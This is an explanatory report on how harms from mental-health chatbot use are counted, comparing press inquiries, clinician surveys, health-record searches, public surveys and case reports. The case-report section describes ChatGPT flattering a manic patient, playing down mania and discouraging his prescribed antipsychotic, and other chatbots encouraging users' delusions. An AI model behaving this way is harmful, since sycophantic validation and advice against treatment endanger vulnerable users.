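In January 2026, the New York Times reporters Valentino-DeVries and Hill reported on the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. More than 30 described dangerous emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to the summary *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*. The newspaper had documented more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbots since 2025.

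*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describes cases reported by clinicians. A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges in one year and found that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville saw seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI.

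Therapists with a frightening case have more reason to talk to a reporter than those with nothing to tell, so the responses do not show that 30% of American therapists have seen such an emergency. If 10,000 therapists had heard about the inquiry and only the 100 with the strongest views had responded, the 30 emergencies would have come from 0.3% of those who could have taken part.

A clinician reporting network has a fixed membership, a written case definition and a regular date for replies, so its organisers can tell a clinician who saw no cases from one who didn't answer. The newspaper's clinicians weren't such a network. They had no shared case definition, and a patient who had both a therapist and a psychiatrist could have appeared twice. The inquiry is best treated as press reporting with unusually well-qualified witnesses. If reporters repeated it a year later and heard of 60 emergencies,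 that wouldn't show that emergencies had doubled.

The Sacramento figure, two in about 30, has a denominator but may still reflect press selection, because reporters would have had little reason to quote a forensic psychiatrist who had evaluated 30 people and found no chatbot involvement.

### Surveys of psychologists and psychiatrists

The American Psychological Association (APA) surveyed psychologists in April 2026 and got 1,242 responses, a completion rate of 6.3%. That rate matches the 19,700 invitations mentioned in epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), but the APA's press release lists over 22,000.

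About 77% of the respondents had patients who used AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Among those psychologists, 36% reported dependency in patients and 15% reported delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, so the Vanderbilt psychologist with seven patients would count once, the same as a colleague with one case.

Because few psychologists responded, even the share who had seen such a case is uncertain. The 15% is about 143 people. The true share among those invited would be 0.7% if none of the psychologists who didn't respond had seen such a case, and 94% if all of them had. Neither extreme is believable, but psychologists who worry about AI were probably more likely to answer.

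In a smaller survey, the published result doesn't match the question. The Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members in early 2026 whether they had treated any cases in which "patient beliefs or symptoms were influenced by interactions with AI or chatbots", and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (2026) instead reports that a third of respondents had encountered someone who used AI for mental health purposes, directly or through a close colleague. That is a much weaker claim, since most people who ask a chatbot about their mood presumably don't develop symptoms because of it. Members of a digital psychiatry society are also more likely than other clinicians to ask patients about AI.

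### How medicine collects suspected side effects

Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster, collects spontaneous reports of suspected side effects. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs it and accepts reports from health professionals and the public. People can report on suspicion alone, because the scheme is meant to catch problems early.

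Most drug side effects are never reported to schemes like this. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Applying that rate to chatbot harm would mean multiplying reports by about 17, but the true factor could easily be larger. Doctors usually know which drugs a patient takes because they prescribed many of them, but they don't prescribe chatbots and may not know that a patient uses one.

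Regulators search these reports for products with an unusually large share of one kind of harm. In an invented example, a regulator has 2,000 reports about chatbots.

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Share about delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| All other chatbots | 36 | 1,764 | 2% |

Dividing 10% by 2% gives a proportional reporting ratio of 5. A common rule flags a product-harm pair if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. Chatbot A would meet all three conditions.

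The calculation ignores how many users each product has, so the flag doesn't mean that A's users are more likely to develop delusions. If A had 20 million users and the others had 9 million between them, A would have one report of delusions per million users and the others would have four. A stands out only because its users report so few other problems. If its developer fixed a billing fault and 90 of the 180 other reports disappeared, the ratio would rise to about 9 with no new cases of delusions. Notoriety bias can also produce a flag. Regulators therefore use flags to decide which reports to investigate, not to estimate risk.

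Paediatric surveillance panels come much closer to measuring a rate. The British Paediatric Surveillance Unit, founded in 1986, sent consultant paediatricians a monthly card listing several rare conditions. The doctors ticked any condition they had seen, or a box for "nothing to report", and typically returned over 90% of the cards. Nearly every consultant took part, and a child with a serious illness would almost always see one, so researchers could divide the cases by the number of children in the country to estimate a rate.

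Suppose a similar panel had 500 psychiatrists, and 450 of them replied one month. If those 450 had treated 27,000 patients and seen nine new cases of chatbot-related delusions, the rate would be one in 3,000 patients. The organisers could also follow up with the 50 who hadn't replied. But the psychiatrists would have to question their patients consistently. If half asked patients about chatbots in January and all did by June, the reported rate could double without any change in the patients.

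The panel would also need a definition of a case. At a January 2026 meeting, summarised in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* (2026), Torous said that researchers had no list of the harms chatbots cause and no methods for measuring them. He added that many researchers were focusing on suicide, although less severe harms also mattered.

### Where a clinician could report a chatbot

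According to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*, the scheme has a specific service for software and AI, and the MHRA has urged family doctors to report errors in clinical tools such as software that summarises appointments. The MHRA's *Digital mental health technology* says the agency also edited the scheme's website to make clear that people can report problems with digital mental health products.

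The MHRA invites reports when a regulated product causes harm or distress, but some mental health apps are legally wellbeing or lifestyle products, not medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot probably isn't a medical device either, because its developer doesn't sell it as a treatment. In the United States, according to the National Academy of Medicine, chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude escape federal regulation unless they are explicitly for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A psychiatrist who blames ChatGPT for a patient's relapse could still try to submit a report, but neither the British nor the American system was designed for that case.

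People also have to recognise the harm and know where to report it. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad studied both in *Digital mental health technology user and public perspectives* and considered whether apps and app stores should link to the Yellow Card scheme. In a June newsletter, the MHRA (2026) asked readers to pass on its guidance about reporting.

Other collections depend on volunteers. Reiter (2026) warns in *AI in Healthcare* that Human Line, a website that collects reports of chatbot harm, has very uneven coverage because most people have never heard of it. In October 2025, contributors to *Psychiatric Times* (2025) knew of no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. By late 2026, there still seemed to be no standing panel of clinicians regularly surveyed about them.

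### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

Researchers at Aarhus University looked for cases in existing clinical notes. They searched nearly 11 million notes on people who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region from September 2022 to June 2025. They used the search terms "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
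| At least one contact with the services | 53,974 |
| A note containing a search term | 126 |
| A note compatible with potentially harmful chatbot use | 38 |

Two researchers independently read the 181 notes that contained a search term and settled disagreements by discussion. Of the 38 patients, 11 had mainly delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had an eating disorder. The other problems, including mania and obsessions, each affected fewer than five patients. The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness.

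The 38 patients found among 53,974 (0.07%) don't give the prevalence of chatbot harm among psychiatric patients, because the clinicians didn't ask every patient about chatbots. The search would also have missed a note that said "AI" or named a different product, such as Replika. If the search found half of the patients whom chatbots had harmed, the true number was 76, and if it found one in 20, the number was 760, or 1.4% of all patients. The 38 could also include people whose illness would have taken the same course without a chatbot.

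A clinician is more likely to write down that a patient talks to ChatGPT all night than that the patient used it to plan a holiday, so it would also be wrong to divide 38 by 126 and conclude that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them.

The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, group leader Søren Dinesen Østergaard attributes part of the increase in harmful cases to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. He also calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible given how the cases came to light, but the study can't show how many went unrecorded.

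### A second search, in Tennessee

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) did a similar search at Vanderbilt. They looked for AI-related words in the December 2022 to April 2026 notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. For 28 of these patients, the notes indicated that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

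The researchers call 28 in 215,712, or 0.013%, a prevalence, although they acknowledge that their way of finding cases could bias it. They also describe the figure as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but its denominator includes every patient who received mental health care. They say it converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Their figure is a share of patients over three years, while OpenAI's are a share of users in one week and a share of messages, so the similarity doesn't confirm their result. The Danish figure of 0.07% matches OpenAI's even more closely, also by coincidence.

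The two record searches can be compared more fairly with each other. The Danish share is five times as high as the Vanderbilt share, mostly because it covers every kind of psychological harm. The 11 Danish patients with delusions make up 0.020% of the total, compared with 0.013% at Vanderbilt, or 0.026% if delusions about AI are included. Both figures could still be far too low, because they depend on what clinicians thought to ask and write down.

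Vanderbilt may also be unrepresentative. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians there searched the records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions. The seven patients whom one Vanderbilt psychologist described to the New York Times would be a quarter of the cases found in the search. That psychologist may see an unusual number of such patients, or other clinicians may ask about AI less often.

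In the Vanderbilt study, 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those whose chatbot use was neutral. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That could be right, but clinicians also tend to take the fullest history when they meet a new patient, so they are more likely to hear about a chatbot then.

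The researchers also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But chatbot use and press coverage of AI psychosis had also grown by then, so the timing is weak evidence that the model contributed to the cases.

### Patients who don't mention the chatbot

*The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) describes a nationally representative American survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, from November 2025. It found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those users had told nobody about it. The survey didn't ask specifically about telling a doctor. But the users were more likely than other young people to have discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, so some of them probably did so without mentioning the chatbot.

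Some people never reach a clinician. Someone who neglects friends to talk to a chatbot may not consider this a medical problem, and someone with grandiose delusions may feel better than ever. Clinicians therefore see more severe cases, often brought in by a relative. They also miss people who die before getting help.

Publicity changes what clinicians look for. At the National Academy of Medicine's meeting, the psychiatrist Ragy Girgis advised colleagues to assume that any patient, especially a young one, is using a chatbot. This is sensible for treatment, but if many clinicians follow the advice, they will record more cases even if chatbots become safer. Researchers could reduce the problem by surveying every patient themselves, as a German university clinic did with people seeking psychotherapy in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*.

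### Asking the public

Surveys of the public can reach people outside the health system, but their results depend heavily on wording. The National Academy of Medicine reports that 22% of American adults have used chatbots for mental health advice, while Torous puts the share of people who have used them for "emotional support" at one in three. In Britain, the charity Mental Health UK asked about support for "mental health or wellbeing" in a November 2025 survey and found 37%, according to Medical Device Network's *New MHRA resources prompts clarity on use of digital mental health tools*. These figures come from different countries and from questions of different breadth. The American survey of young people found 13.1% one year and 19.2% the next, but its wording had changed slightly, so part of that increase may not be real.

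These figures measure use, so they are better evidence of exposure than of harm. Opinion surveys don't measure harm either. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. More of them thought that chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than thought that chatbots help, although many weren't sure. In the survey of young people, 91.7% of users rated the advice as somewhat or very helpful. The adults in the Pew survey were mostly judging what happens to others, perhaps from news stories. The young people may have been judging how pleasant the advice was, as the investigators warned.

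A survey could ask directly whether a chatbot had caused a psychotic episode, but it would probably find too few cases. If this had happened to one adult in 10,000, a sample the size of Pew's would contain 0.35 cases on average, and about 70% of such samples would contain none. If 1% of respondents misunderstood the question and said yes, they would add about 35 false cases. Surveys are more useful for common problems such as lost sleep or dependence, where a few mistaken answers matter less.

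### What case reports add

A clinical case report can't show how often something happens, but it can include a diagnosis, a drug history and sometimes the chatbot conversation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) includes all three. The patient, a man in his thirties, came to a British emergency department after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event and then sleeping for about five hours over six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

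The patient gave the psychiatrists a transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT. "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed," ChatGPT told him. It also played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice. Some of its other advice was sound, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. He didn't ask for flattery in the transcript, though he may have in another conversation.

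Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a more likely cause of the episode than the chatbot. The case is better evidence that a chatbot can interfere with treatment, because the advice, the refusal and the patient's explanation are all on record. Even so, the chatbot may not have been decisive, since the patient later stopped taking olanzapine again, after his care plan had restricted his use of chatbots.

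Other cases have similar complications. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the chat log showed the chatbot had encouraged the belief, but that she had also been short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages on her phone, some suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The messages began three months before she reached hospital, but she also had a fever and confusion, and doctors investigated her for a physical illness.

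Psychosis can also precede heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media contained coded messages for him. He began spending most evenings with an AI system after he had been diagnosed with psychosis and treatment had helped little. His illness may have led him to the chatbot, which might then have made it worse.

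According to *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, no reported case has yet established that a chatbot caused a delusion. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* quotes a psychiatrist who calls the question of cause a "chicken and egg" problem. It also describes a study, run with Stanford University, of patients' chat logs.

Torous and two colleagues distinguish four roles for a chatbot: a catalyst that sets off new symptoms, an amplifier that worsens existing ones, a co-author that develops a delusion with the user, and the object of the delusion. Bergson and colleagues sorted their 28 cases by these roles and found 18 amplifiers, six objects, three catalysts and no co-authors. One case fitted none of the roles.

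Cases in which a chatbot drives a previously healthy person to psychosis make striking news stories, but the small number of catalysts suggests that they are uncommon among the cases clinicians record. The absence of co-authors is less informative, because a clinician would have to see how the delusion developed from message to message to recognise one, and clinical notes rarely include the conversation. Shah and Morrin's transcript, in which the chatbot suggested ways to promote the patient's spiritual revelations, could plausibly have counted as a co-author case.

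### Six sources compared

The ratings in this table are for typical cases. Clinician panels are included on the assumption that one would follow the paediatric model.

| Source | Denominator | Harms it tends to include | Causal detail | Speed | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press lists | None | Dramatic, public or litigated events | Usually little about the system, though court papers may help | Days, or years if a lawsuit reveals the case | News value and fame |
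| Mandatory reports | Sometimes, such as test miles | Events above a legal threshold that the company knows about | Varies, and companies may withhold key facts | Days to weeks | Thresholds and differences in detection |
| Company logs | Users, conversations or test runs | Behaviour on the company's own system, including failed attempts | Often the whole conversation, but not what happened to the user | Immediate for the company, uncertain for the public | The company chooses what to measure and publish |
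| Clinician panels | Members who reply, or their patients | Illness serious enough to reach care | Diagnosis and history, plus chat logs if patients share them | About a month | Who reaches care and whether clinicians ask about AI |
| Health records | All patients whose notes researchers search | Illness that a clinician linked to AI in writing | Diagnosis, treatment and timing, but rarely the conversation | Months to years | What clinicians ask about and write down |
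| Population surveys | Everyone in the sampled population | Common and milder harms, including those outside care | The person's own account | Weeks to months | Wording, non-response and the absence of people who are very ill or have died |
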